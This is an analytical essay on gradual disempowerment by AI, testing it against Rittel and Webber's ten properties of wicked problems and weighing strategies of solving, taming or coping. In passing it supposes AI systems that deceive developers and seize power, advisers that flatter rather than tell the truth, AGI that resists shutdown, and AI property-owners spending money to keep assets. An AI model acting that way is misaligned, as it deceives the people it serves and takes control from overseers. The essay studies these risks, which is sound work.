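# Wicked problems and polycentric governance as guides to what can be done about gradual disempowerment by AI

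## Gradual disempowerment and the question of what can be done about it

Gradual disempowerment is a step-by-step and possibly irreversible loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces human participation. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) named the idea and is its best-known statement. Most earlier accounts of AI catastrophe involve an event, such as an AI system deceiving its developers and seizing power, or someone using AI to make a weapon. Gradual disempowerment could happen without such an event, even if every AI system obeyed its instructions. In this scenario, companies, ministries and film studios replace staff with AI because it costs less and works faster. Each decision may make sense to the person who makes it, but as the decisions add up, people could end up holding too few influential jobs and offices to steer their society.

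By October 2026 the scenario had reached American network news. In CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, researchers said that the time to prepare is now. It is much less clear what preparing would involve.

### Risk without an accident or a culprit

Analysts have tended to sort the dangers of AI into misuse, where somebody uses a system to do harm (a faked video, an automated fraud), and accident, where a system behaves in a way its makers did not intend (a self-driving car misreads the road). *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) argues that this leaves out a good deal, and proposes also considering structural risks, which arise from incentives and from how institutions interact rather than from a single accident or misuse.

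Their example is the European railway system before the First World War. Because the timetables interlocked, a country had to mobilise its army quickly and all at once or not at all. On one prominent reading, this helped turn defensive fears into a general war, even though the trains ran as their designers intended and nobody misused them. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered.

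Stopping a malicious user or making an engineer more careful sharply reduces a misuse or accident risk, but changing one person's behavior leaves a structural risk about the same, because others face the same pressures. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare structural risk to an avalanche, where asking how the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set it off.

Real cases usually have more than one kind of cause. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They worried that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. The crash looks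 like an accident, and better engineers might have helped, but these incentives were a large part of the cause.

If the problem lies in incentives, people have to change their behaviour together. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say this requires a sufficiently common definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw lines, technical means of monitoring those lines, and political means of punishing anyone who crosses them. Rival states have managed this before, at least for a while, with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals. But governments could count missile launchers and name the chemicals. Nobody has a comparable measure of human influence, and researchers still disagree about how to state the problem.

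### The argument in six claims

Kulveit and colleagues extend this kind of reasoning from particular technologies to whole societies. Their argument runs as follows.

1. People take part in large societal systems, such as economies and governments, and these systems broadly produce what people want. Nothing about the systems guarantees this.
2. Two things keep them in line: deliberate human actions such as voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems' reliance on human labour and thought.
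3. If the systems come to rely less on people, both of these weaken, and outcomes may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems depend on one another, so trouble in one makes trouble in the rest. A company can turn economic power into favourable regulation, and the regulation into more economic power.
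6. If the systems drift together, people may end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps even to keep themselves alive.

The first claim requires only that economies and states have, on the whole, let people live longer and grow richer, so it can be true despite wars and pollution.

The argument depends mostly on the second claim. Voting and buying are forms of explicit control, which people use on purpose and notice when they lose. Implicit alignment is the tendency of institutions to serve people because they depend on people's labour, taxes and cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues point out that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it.

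A state funded by taxes on wages has a fiscal reason to want its people healthy, educated and employed, whatever its rulers feel about them. A general strike or mass emigration would hurt it. If AI systems did most of the paid work and the state taxed the companies that own them instead, schools would become an expense with no return to the budget, and a strike by people whose work nobody needs would not hurt the government. This loss of implicit alignment would weaken explicit control too. People might keep the right to vote on paper, but the government would have lost much of its reason to respect the result, while the firms that fund it would have gained a strong claim on its attention.

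Rentier states, which live on oil or mineral income, are a rough precedent. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), a proposal for taxing AI use, draws the comparison and names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as places where most citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, which show that a government that does not need its citizens' taxes can still treat them generously. But the citizens lack leverage if it stops. Norway fits the argument less well, since it had a working democracy before it had oil and has kept it. Every oil state so far has also needed human soldiers and officials, so none of them shows what happens when that need disappears too.

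People might let this happen because the early adopters of AI succeed. *Gradual disempowerment*, an introduction to the problem by 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers with large social impact, describes a financial firm whose AI traders outperform its rivals' human traders, so the rivals buy AI traders too. Later, a corporate board tries to overrule its AI advisers and the share price falls. The fifth claim is a reason political resistance might fail. A state might try to protect human jobs, but companies that profit from replacing people can spend those profits on changing policy and public opinion.

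None of this is proof. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they share the assumption that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose their influence. That assumption deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets, because a society in which most people have lost their income and their say may not be stable enough to build data centres in. Direct evidence is also hard to find. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for patterns of disempowerment in people's actual use of language models, but separates these from the more permanent, structural and pervasive kind that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The two would connect if teams of people and AI produced work that reflected human values less well than people's own work did, but still outcompeted it.

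### Four kinds of intervention

Kulveit and colleagues do suggest responses, of four kinds:

- **Measuring human influence.** Researchers could develop metrics that track how much people, as against AI systems, shape economic, cultural and political life.
- **Limiting AI influence.** Governments could tax AI-generated revenue progressively.
- **Strengthening human influence.** Developers could build AI delegates that represent people's interests and still hold their own against other AI systems.
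- **Aligning whole systems.** Researchers could study "ecosystem alignment", meaning how to maintain human values in a system of many people, institutions and AIs.

Each of these is hard to carry out. A metric has to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces them. A doctor who approves nearly every recommendation a diagnostic system makes could be exercising judgment with a good tool or just signing forms. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts that Kulveit and colleagues list this distinction among their research priorities, along with finding the thresholds past which human influence is critically compromised. The same paper warns that decreases in control may be too subtle to detect before people have ceded authority, and that the concept still lacks a formal framework even for military systems alone.

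A tax on AI might slow the replacement of workers, and it would raise money to support them. But a government that can fill its treasury with AI taxes no longer needs its citizens for revenue, as in the example above. Whether the tax helps citizens on balance depends on details such as whether the money goes to the government or directly to citizens as a right. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* urges governments to pass such a tax before they lose all incentive to do so. Limits on AI more generally face the objection that they are only stopgaps. AI delegates raise the original difficulty on a smaller scale, because somebody has to check that a delegate really represents the person it acts for.

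Despite offering this list, Kulveit and colleagues state in bold on the paper's website that "no one has a concrete plausible plan for stopping gradual human disempowerment". They add that methods for making individual AI systems follow their designers' intentions will not be enough. A few months after publication, co-author Raymond Douglas wrote in *Gradual disempowerment concrete research projects* that the paper was mostly about how things might go wrong, though much of the interest since had been in solutions.

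### Tractability

Tractability is how much progress on a problem we can expect from additional effort. *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, from 80,000 Hours, calls it solvability and treats it as one of three factors that roughly multiply together. The other two are scale (how many people the problem affects, how badly and for how long) and neglectedness (how little effort it already gets). 80,000 Hours has also expressed solvability as the percentage of a problem that doubling the resources would solve. This might be 10 to 100% for a problem where progress is easy, and about 1% for one where it is slow.

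Because the factors are multiplied, a hard problem can still be a good one to work on if it is large and almost nobody is working on it. Suppose two problems are equal in scale, and doubling the effort would solve 20% of the first but only 1% of the second. If the first already has forty times as many people working on it, an extra person achieves about twice as much on the second, because a fortieth of 20% is only 0.5%. But if a problem's solvability is zero, the whole product is zero.

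A convincing diagnosis can still leave that figure close to zero. Explaining a harm requires only knowing its causes, but acting on it requires a cause that some particular person or body is able and willing to change, and a way to tell afterwards whether the change helped. Competition between firms and states can explain the harm, but no one is in a position to stop it. The fifth claim adds to the difficulty. The more tightly the economy, the state and culture reinforce one another, the stronger the argument that the danger is real, but the less a remedy applied to only one of them can be expected to last.

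It is also hard to tell afterwards whether an intervention worked. Scared Straight, an American programme that showed young offenders life in prison, looked like a success because participants went on to commit fewer crimes than before. Comparison with similar young people who had not taken part showed that it probably caused crime. Efforts to prevent the disempowerment of a whole civilisation can't be tested this way, because there is no comparison group.

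80,000 Hours' profile of gradual disempowerment, first published in April 2025 and marked "exploratory", says it is unclear what anyone could do about the risk if it is real. The profile includes a possible lack of good solutions among the reasons not to prioritise the problem, and guesses that the best way to help is more research. In June 2025, 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* placed the issue among "emerging priorities" that are more speculative for now. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* finds "no convincing proposals to prevent this" so far, but suggests that the right person could have more impact by pioneering an issue like this one than by working on the organisation's top three problems.

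That follows from the arithmetic and from what 80,000 Hours describes as its relative openness to issues where it is very uncertain what to do, though it sounds contradictory. The profile gives no figure for solvability, and its verdict is closer to "unknown" than to "low". A problem of unknown solvability can be a reasonable bet for somebody choosing a research career. Douglas thinks a motivated undergraduate could make useful progress on many of his suggested projects in 10 to 20 hours, but that progress would be in understanding the problem and would give very little help to a finance minister deciding what to enact this year.

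### Ideas from planning and institutional economics

Planners and political economists have long dealt with problems that nobody can solve outright, and several of their ideas bear on what such a minister might do. A wicked problem is a social problem with no definitive formulation, no stopping rule and no conclusive test of a solution, so a complete plan may never arrive. Taming such a problem means carving out a part with a settled definition and a recognisable solution, while coping means managing the rest. In a super wicked problem, time is also running out, central authority is weak, those seeking a solution help cause the problem, and policy discounts the future irrationally. Applied forward reasoning is a response to super wicked problems that involves choosing a policy by tracing how it could become harder to reverse, gain support and spread. Muddling through, Charles Lindblom's account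 of how officials actually make policy, relies on small comparisons, small steps and mutual adjustment among interested parties. A clumsy solution draws on several opposed views of a problem without letting any of them prevail. Polycentric governance divides authority among many partly independent decision centres that take account of one another under shared rules. Under experimentalist governance, local units pursue broad common goals in their own way, report their results, face peer review and revise the goals based on what they learn.

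## What a wicked problem is, and whether gradual disempowerment is one

The term "wicked problem" comes from city planning. By the late 1960s American professionals had paved the streets, piped in clean water and nearly eliminated the most dreaded diseases, yet the public was protesting against their freeways, schools and urban renewal schemes. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, Rittel and Webber (1973) partly blamed the professions' mistaken assumption that they could solve social problems the way scientists and engineers solve theirs.

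Rittel and Webber, who taught design and city planning at Berkeley, called the usual problems of science and engineering "tame". Their examples were solving an equation, working out the structure of an unknown compound and forcing checkmate in five moves. Someone working on a tame problem knows what the task is and can tell when it is done. Neither is true of choosing a freeway route, changing a school curriculum or dealing with street crime. They called these problems "wicked", meaning tricky or vicious rather than evil. They thought it wrong to treat a wicked problem as tame, or to tame one too early.

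Rittel and Webber described wicked problems by ten properties and counted nearly all public policy problems as wicked, so we learn little about gradual disempowerment just by calling it wicked. It is more useful to know where it differs from the pattern those properties describe, because advice about wicked problems may fail at those points.

### 1. No definitive formulation

Rittel and Webber argue that nobody can write a statement of a wicked problem that contains everything needed to solve it, as one can for a chess problem. The information a planner needs depends on the solution the planner has in mind. Poverty, for example, might be caused by a weak economy, a lack of skills or poor health. A planner who blames a lack of skills has to study schools and decide what is wrong with them, while one who blames poor health has to study clinics. Choosing a cause also means choosing a remedy,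 so the planner can't gather all the facts before looking for a solution.

Gradual disempowerment has a one-sentence definition, but it doesn't specify who loses influence or who, if anyone, gains it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity as a whole could lose influence. AI systems may work too fast and on too large a scale for people to oversee, so even politicians could be approving decisions they no longer shape.

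A rival view is that a few people would end up with power. If machines did all the work, wages would disappear and income would go to the owners of the machines, who would be people unless the law let AI systems hold property. These owners would also be the customers, so companies, including film studios, would still have to please them. The owners and rulers would lose power too only if the heads of a few governments and AI companies competed so hard that they all lost control. But these leaders would be few enough to negotiate, and AI advisers could warn them. Most people might lose their influence, but a small elite would keep its own unless the AI systems were misaligned, meaning they pursued aims their owners did not share.

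Greenblatt (2025) takes roughly this position in *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*, doubting that all humans would lose power but finding it quite plausible that a smaller group would gain a great deal. *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays on what happens when powerful people no longer need workers, likewise refers to the "vast majority" of humanity.

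A decent reply is that the elite might consist of hundreds of officials, executives and owners who distrust one another. AI companies might also find that flattering advisers sell better than truthful ones, so the warnings would not come. The dispute is largely about whether people who still hold formal power could use it together.

The answer affects what a government should do. If the danger is a few people holding too much power, spreading access to AI makes sense. Greenblatt's first choice is a rule requiring AI companies to let outsiders retrain their models in depth, so that many firms could compete to offer versions loyal to the user. The second is a capable AI representative for every person. But if competition is taking control from everyone, elites included, giving everyone a better AI system might only speed up delegation. One commenter on Greenblatt's post asked what a representative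 could do for a manual worker with nothing left to bargain with, and another asked what would happen if governments ran far more powerful systems than their citizens did. Limits on delegation look better if everyone is losing control, though they could worsen the concentration of power if a government exempted itself.

Duvenaud, who co-wrote the 2025 paper with Kulveit, has suggested a third formulation, that gradual disempowerment may be a subset or extension of the alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems do what people want. Technical researchers would then have much of the work to do. Handing decisions to a well-aligned system might also be an improvement, since people are often selfish and badly informed. Kulveit and colleagues judge institutions by how well they give people what they want, but admit that it isn't clear what this means for something as large as a society.

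Evidence could settle part of this question. For example, whether legislatures let AI systems own assets will be a matter of public record. But no fact can settle whether anything is wrong with a society whose people live well but decide nothing, so gradual disempowerment has this property of wicked problems.

### 2. No stopping rule

Rittel and Webber write that social problems are at best "re-solved—over and over again". Unlike a chess player who has found the checkmate, their planner could always do better, and stops only because time, money or patience has run out.

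Preventing disempowerment has no end point either. Even if every ministry and newspaper in a country depended on people this year, the country would have to keep it that way next year, when the software that could replace them would be cheaper.

Failure may be harder to recover from with gradual disempowerment than with other wicked problems. A city that botches an anti-poverty programme can try another, because it still has voters, officials and tax revenue. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even the most abhorrent systems of the past relied on people. People therefore kept some influence, and systems that could not meet basic needs eventually collapsed. If institutions stopped relying on people, this form of correction would disappear too, and those who wanted to try again might have no means of doing so.

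Nobody knows whether there is a point of no return, or where it lies. If power ended up with a few people, they could in principle hand some of it back, so the outcome would be less final for humanity as a whole, though perhaps not for those outside that group. But planners can only keep doing better while they are able to act. Gradual disempowerment therefore partly meets this property, because success has no end point but the attempts might end.

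### 3. Solutions are good or bad, not true or false

Two chemists who independently check the proposed structure of a compound will normally agree on whether it is correct. When a city proposes a freeway, many people have an equal claim to judge the plan, and none of them can set the rules for deciding who is right. They call the plan better, worse or good enough, depending on their interests and values.

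Kulveit and colleagues describe "relative disempowerment," in which people stay rich or grow richer through investments or state payments while their share of economic and political decisions shrinks. Crime might fall and public services might improve. A pensioner who wants security could reasonably call this a success, while a trade unionist who agreed on the facts could call it a defeat.

Most of this disagreement would vanish under what "Gradual Disempowerment" calls absolute disempowerment, where people struggle to afford food or energy in an economy that looks wealthy. Hardly anyone would defend that. But governments would have to choose their policies long before then, while people still disagreed about whether anything was wrong, so gradual disempowerment has this property of a wicked problem.

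### 4. No immediate and no ultimate test

The few people who care about a tame problem can test a solution immediately, but a solution to a wicked problem keeps having consequences over a practically unlimited period. Rittel and Webber warn that later consequences can outweigh the early benefits.

Gradual disempowerment seems especially prone to this. Kulveit and colleagues describe how using one institution to correct another can shift the burden. A state that regulates publishing to protect its citizens from harmful AI-made culture, for example, gains power over how they understand the world, including the state itself. Giving citizens more direct power over government instead would make it easier for anything that distorts the culture to distort the government too. Either policy could do what its sponsors promised for several years while moving the danger somewhere else.

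Ordinary statistics might not reveal this, since an economy can grow while less and less of it serves people. Kulveit and colleagues propose additional measures, including AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, and the amount AI systems spend without supervision. They also suggest tracking the complexity of legislation to see whether people can still understand the law, although it was hard to understand long before AI. These measures could show how far delegation had gone, but without a comparison group they could not show that a particular law had slowed it, so gradual disempowerment has this property of a wicked problem.

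### 5. Every solution is a one-shot operation

Rittel and Webber write that one cannot "build a freeway to see how it works" and then easily correct it, because by then the money is gone and people have lost their homes. An experimental curriculum likewise affects its pupils into adult life. A lost game of chess, by contrast, rarely matters to anyone except the players.

Many measures against disempowerment would be easier to undo than a freeway. A city could require that only human caseworkers refuse housing benefit, compare its results after a year with those of a neighbouring city without the rule, and drop the rule if it only caused delays. Rittel and Webber would object that people who waited longer for their money can't get that time back. They would be right, but the harm would be limited, and the city would have learned something about the rule's effects.

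Other changes are much harder to reverse. If a benefits agency dismisses its caseworkers and stops training new ones, it may find nobody to rehire five years later. Kulveit and colleagues expect this loss of skills to start before AI can do the work, because firms and individuals will stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace. Letting AI systems own property could be even harder to undo, since the systems could spend money to keep it, and a worldwide loss of human influence might be permanent.

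Rittel and Webber warned planners against acting too confidently. In gradual disempowerment, the changes that are hardest to reverse are mostly steps towards delegating to AI, and they can happen while a government does nothing. It is usually easier to repeal a rule that requires people to take part in a decision than to rebuild a lost profession.

Reversible trials are limited because they all take place while governments and companies still need people. A rule that works now might fail if that need disappeared, and no city can test this in advance. Gradual disempowerment therefore partly has this property, since many local measures allow trial and error but the global outcome may not.

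### 6. No complete list of possible solutions

Chess has a finite set of rules that determine which moves are allowed, but no such rules limit the possible responses to street crime. Rittel and Webber list disarming the police, repealing the laws that make certain acts crimes, giving free loot to would-be thieves, and shooting all criminals. Some of these are absurd or monstrous, but people have to use their judgement to rule them out, and they can never be sure that they have thought of every option.

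Kulveit and colleagues propose four kinds of intervention, and people can keep inventing measures of each kind. Greenblatt's rule on retraining shows that the list is still open. Greenblatt spent about an hour and a half on the post proposing it, and one of the writers of *The Intelligence Curse*, who had already thought about remedies at length, replied that it was a great idea and possibly new to them. The idea has precedents in other industries, though, such as the shared software that underlies many competing web browsers.

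Gradual disempowerment has this property, and even has a counterpart to cutting crime by repealing laws. A government could "restore" human influence by counting every decision of a person's AI delegate as that person's own. This might be a real remedy or a bookkeeping trick, depending on how well the delegate represents the person.

### 7. Every wicked problem is essentially unique

Rittel and Webber argue that two problems can share many features and still differ in one that matters more than all the rest. A city building a subway may look like San Francisco, but if its commuters have different habits, San Francisco's solutions may not suit it.

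Climate policy is only a partial guide to dealing with gradual disempowerment. In both cases, many firms and states benefit from doing a little more of something that harms everyone later. But influence, unlike carbon dioxide, has no unit of measurement. Harmless substitutes are also harder to find. A factory owner has no particular wish to emit carbon and may accept a cleaner process that makes the same product, but an employer who replaces staff with AI often wants precisely the saving that comes from not needing staff. Most importantly, disempowerment would weaken the people who had to stop it, whereas a warmer climate does not in itself take away people's power to pass climate laws.

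Rittel and Webber object to transferring a solution directly, but a government can still borrow a policy if it first asks why the policy worked in its original setting and whether the same conditions hold. A carbon tax works by putting a price on emissions, which are very close to the harm itself. Accountants could measure a company's AI revenue, but revenue is only loosely related to how much influence people have lost. A cheap system that drafted all of a country's laws might earn very little. International targets for human influence would also lack a good measure. Methods of building political support for a policy depend less on measurement, so they may transfer better.

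Gradual disempowerment has this property, but it would be hard to find a social problem that doesn't, because Rittel and Webber claim only that there "might be" a further distinguishing feature.

### 8. Every wicked problem is a symptom of another problem

Street crime could be a symptom of poverty, wealth, permissiveness or general moral decay. Rittel and Webber say that a planner can't use logic to decide at which level to tackle it. The more broadly a problem is defined, the harder it is to do anything about, but treating a symptom leaves its cause in place and may make that cause harder to treat. This is one reason they distrusted small steps. They also say that members of an organisation tend to see its problems on a level below their own, so a police chief asked what is wrong with the police will probably say they need better hardware.

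Suppose a call centre replaces its staff with AI because its rivals have done so, and they did so because investors reward lower costs. The government allows this because it fears falling behind other countries. Each problem is a symptom of the next, and the last is competition between states, which no ministry can abolish.

Like the police chief, an AI company might ask for better monitoring software, and a labour ministry might ask for more money for retraining. Both could be useful, but they wouldn't change the competition, so gradual disempowerment has this property.

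### 9. The choice of explanation determines the remedy

Suppose a city blames street crime on a shortage of police and hires more officers. Arrests rise, but so do offences. Supporters of the policy can say that crime would have risen faster without it, or that it needs more time to work. In science, a failed prediction normally counts against a hypothesis, but Rittel and Webber argue that nobody can test a planner's explanation so decisively, so people choose the one that best fits their intentions and the actions available to them.

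White-collar work in the United States is a current case. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a non-profit that helps workers adapt to AI, reported that the country had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the 33.4 million expected from the pre-pandemic trend (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers wrote that the shortfall came from employers hiring fewer people, not from layoffs. In industries that use AI widely, the share of job postings at entry level was 3 to 8% below its recent average, while across the broader economy it had hardly changed.

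AI could explain this if companies now give junior staff's routine work to software. But the researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed. Unemployment among young graduates, a related problem, has risen too. McKinsey Quarterly cites economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York who attribute much of that rise to remote work, which makes beginners harder to train. All4Ed (2026), an education advocacy group, cites a Cleveland Fed study that found graduates' job-finding rates declined over several decades, starting well before the pandemic or AI.

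What should be done, and by whom, depends on which explanation is right. If interest rates caused the shortfall, the response is up to the central bank. If the pandemic boom is to blame, the best policy may be to wait. If the cause is remote work, employers could bring beginners back to the office. The shortfall is an early sign of the problem that Kulveit and colleagues describe only if AI caused it.

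RAISE US started with more than $500 million to spend on education and training, according to *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026), and its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. Training is a remedy that such a group can provide while its partners go on selling AI. This fits Rittel and Webber's account, in which people choose explanations that suit their intentions. It does not make the finding wrong, and the researchers raised the rival causes themselves.

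The same explanation can still lead to different remedies. Irwin and Brown also describe a proposal by Gene Sperling, who advised three US presidents on the economy. Sperling wants to use revenue from AI-driven productivity to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. He puts full employment ahead of cash payments because a tight job market lets workers demand better wages and conditions. His proposal would do more than training alone to keep employers dependent on people, but because the money would come from AI, it would do less to keep the government dependent on them.

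Rittel and Webber probably also underrate what evidence can do. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a study for the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 using records of what people used AI for. In the occupations most exposed to AI, real wage growth declined by 6.7% after 2023, but they found no detectable effect on the number of jobs. This counts against AI as the main cause of the shortfall up to 2025. It doesn't rule AI out, because a stable total for an occupation can hide a fall in junior hiring, and the data stop before 2026. The figures on job postings have a similar weakness, because software companies, for example, use a lot of AI and also hired heavily during the pandemic.

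Even if AI accounted for every missing job, the missing jobs would be less than 5% of white-collar employment on the old trend. That would matter a great deal to the people who were never hired, but companies and the state would still depend heavily on human work. Gradual disempowerment has this property. Better evidence can make some explanations less likely, but several remain plausible so far, and people are already choosing remedies.

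### 10. The planner has no right to be wrong

Nobody blames scientists for proposing a hypothesis that turns out to be false, as long as they followed the rules. Rittel and Webber take this idea from the philosopher Karl Popper, but argue that planners don't have the same immunity, because planners are liable for what they do to people's lives.

Their planner is a professional with a client. If a freeway ruins a neighbourhood, the residents know whom to hold responsible. With gradual disempowerment, it is hard to say who the planner is. A researcher who proposes a bad measure of human influence is not blamed for it, because scientists are allowed to be wrong. A finance minister answers to voters, but only in one country and perhaps for only a few years. The directors of a company that replaces its staff answer to shareholders, who are more likely to punish them for moving too slowly than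 too quickly.

Officials would also become less accountable to voters as they came to depend on them less. Gradual disempowerment partly fits this property. Mistakes could hurt people as badly as Rittel and Webber feared, but responsibility is spread among people who each control only a small part of the outcome, and some of them are penalized for being careful.

### Artificial general intelligence as a wicked problem

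Rittel and Webber did not say how many of their ten properties a problem must have to be wicked, but gradual disempowerment has seven in full and three in part, which makes it wicked by any reasonable reading. The three fit only in part because Rittel and Webber assumed that society would survive the planner's mistakes, with voters who could complain and officials who could try again.

In *The Wicked Nature of AGI*, Doker (2025) applied the same ten properties to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or surpass people across many domains, and found that all ten fit. Doker argues that laws written for products with a fixed purpose, such as the European Union's AI Act, can't deal with a technology that has none.

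| Property | Gradual disempowerment | AGI, according to Doker |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No definitive formulation | Met: the remedy depends on who loses power | Experts disagree about what AGI is |
| 2. No stopping rule | Partly met: success has no end point, but failure may have one | AGI may keep developing and resist shutdown |
| 3. Good or bad, not true or false | Met: people value comfort and influence differently | People disagree about which values AGI should follow |
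| 4. No immediate or ultimate test | Met: a remedy can move the danger elsewhere | Early gains can hide later harm |
| 5. One-shot operation | Partly met: local measures are often reversible | Laws and AGI's own decisions may both be irreversible |
| 6. No complete list of solutions | Met: people are still inventing new remedies | Countries regulate AI in many different ways |
| 7. Essentially unique | Met: it weakens the people who would have to stop it | Humans have never met an equal or superior intelligence |
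| 8. Symptom of another problem | Met: competition lies behind it | Profit and researchers' ambition lie behind it |
| 9. Rival explanations | Met: several causes fit the same job figures | Each profession sees a different problem |
| 10. No right to be wrong | Partly met: there is no single planner | Regulators are the planners |

Doker often treats the technology itself as the problem. Under the first property, for instance, Doker discusses rival definitions of intelligence. Rittel and Webber were concerned with the difficulty of working out what to do, which could remain even after a government adopted a definition of AGI. Under the second property, Doker argues that AGI has no natural end point because it could keep getting better, perhaps by improving itself. Rittel and Webber meant that the planner's work has no natural end. A problem can stay tame while the technology improves, as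 finding checkmate in five moves has during decades of progress in chess programs.

This affects when governments should act and what their laws should cover. Doker considers the transition to AGI the best time to work out how to regulate AGI. Gradual disempowerment has no comparable starting point, since it could result from many small changes. A law that applied only to AGI could miss a welfare office that had already handed its decisions to a much simpler system.

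Doker stays closer to Rittel and Webber when writing about regulation. The AI Act does not mention AGI, and Doker treats this omission as a one-shot decision because other countries take the Act as a model. For example, a bill submitted to the Turkish parliament in 2024 drew heavily on it. Doker also has a clearer answer to who the planner is, since regulators can at least try to supervise the few companies that might build AGI. Regulators are in a weaker position with gradual disempowerment, because they are also employers with budgets and may be replacing their own inspectors with AI.

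## Solving, taming or coping: dividing the problem into manageable parts

*Coping, taming or solving* (Daviter, 2017) distinguishes three strategies a government can choose from when it faces a wicked problem. It can try to solve the whole problem, tame it by reducing it to something manageable, or cope with it by accepting that it will stay fragmented and uncertain. Daviter argues that none of these is always best, because each involves trade-offs.

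### What each strategy gives up

A government that tries to solve a wicked problem takes on as much of it as possible at once. It may bring every affected group into the decision, or strengthen central control so that all departments follow one plan. These methods conflict, since every extra participant makes it harder to keep to a single plan, and neither gives the government a way to know when it has done enough. Taking on so much also makes the problem harder to manage. After the terrorist attacks of 2001, the United States moved much of its crisis administration into the new Department of Homeland Security. Daviter cites research finding that the focus on terrorism drew resources away from other work and left the country less prepared. A department for preserving human influence would have to watch companies, courts, schools and film studios at once.

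A government that tames a problem separates out a relatively simple part and gives it to a body with suitable expertise, as many countries give monetary policy to a central bank. Deciding early what the problem is and how to judge success lets the body act quickly and makes clear who is responsible. But the problem is less well understood because rival views go unexplored, and the remedy may make the neglected parts worse. Daviter's example is making drug use a crime and leaving it to the police. A sharp rise in arrests can occur without showing that the problem has shrunk, and mass imprisonment may do harm of its own.

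In coping, several bodies deal with overlapping parts of the problem, sometimes through contradictory policies. They move away from obvious harms even when they disagree about goals, and they keep revising both their methods and their aims. They give up coherence and any hope of finishing. Coping also depends on noticing mistakes in time, so Daviter warns that it may be a poor choice when mistakes are irreversible or the problem cannot be divided.

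Roberts (2000), in *Wicked Problems and Network Approaches to Resolution*, sorts strategies by how power is distributed. If a few people hold power, they can use an authoritative strategy, Roberts's name for taming, in which everyone else agrees to let them define the problem and choose the remedy. If power is dispersed and contested, people use competitive strategies, in which each side tries to win the right to define the problem. If power is dispersed but not contested, they can collaborate.

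Competition can produce new ideas and stop any one group from entrenching itself, but it can also end in deadlock. Opponents fought for years over dredging the Port of Oakland, while the Port of Los Angeles cooperated with neighbouring cities and took business that Oakland couldn't handle. Collaboration spreads costs and risks, but it requires many meetings and can leave people disagreeing more than when they started.

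Power is dispersed among AI companies and states, which compete hard for more, so Roberts's scheme points to competitive strategies. But competition is a large part of what drives delegation to AI. The scheme also takes the distribution of power as given, while gradual disempowerment would change it. A country might begin with unions, companies and ministries arguing over AI and end with a few owners who could impose their own answer. Roberts warns that authoritative strategies, which leave problems to experts, distance citizens from the important issues of their time. An agency that protected human influence without involving the public would therefore add slightly to disempowerment.

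*Wicked and less wicked problems* (Alford and Head, 2017) proposes matching the type of collaboration to the type of problem. According to a summary by ANZSOG, a school of government serving Australia and New Zealand, the reason is that people have treated all wicked problems as equally wicked and so have applied one approach to all of them. Alford and Head also want a more realistic standard of success, under which a government can succeed by making progress on a problem or managing it better, even if it doesn't solve it.

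The same matching could apply to the parts of gradual disempowerment. Whether a bank must have a person review each loan refusal is a moderately wicked question. Banks and borrowers will disagree, but they know what a loan refusal is, and a regulator has authority over it. How much of a country's music should be written by people rather than AI is a much more wicked question, because people don't agree on what would count as harm and there is no obvious body to decide. A government could reasonably tame the first question and cope with the second.

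### Three premises behind taming

The case for taming gradual disempowerment rests on three premises:

1. People can work on one part of the problem without first dealing with the rest.
2. They can measure their progress on that part.
3. Gains on separate parts add up to a gain on the whole.

If all three hold, a series of limited projects could achieve much of what a complete plan would, without anyone having to write one.

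Daviter points out that a problem can be highly interconnected without being indivisible, so the interaction Kulveit and colleagues describe between the economy, the state and culture doesn't necessarily prevent governments from working on each part separately. Food safety, drug abuse and forced migration all have many causes, and governments still divide the work on them. Similarly, a country could require human judges to decide prison sentences without first settling how to tax AI. But the rule would last only as long as the legislature protected it, and legislators might stop protecting it if they came to depend on AI companies for revenue. The parts can probably be handled separately for years, though it is less clear that this would work for decades.

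Measurement is easiest where people follow a formal procedure. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, propose three measures based on "decisive coalitions", groups whose members can settle a decision if they agree. The measures track how these coalitions are distributed, how large the smallest ones are, and who belongs to them.

In a committee of nine that decides by majority, any five members can carry a vote, which makes 126 possible coalitions of the minimum size. If all nine members are people, all 126 coalitions consist entirely of people. If AI systems take three of the seats, only six do. People still hold two-thirds of the seats, but they have lost 95% of the ways to decide something without an AI system's vote. Once AI systems hold five seats, people can't carry a vote alone. Counting seats is therefore a poor way to measure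 how quickly people lose the ability to decide without AI systems.

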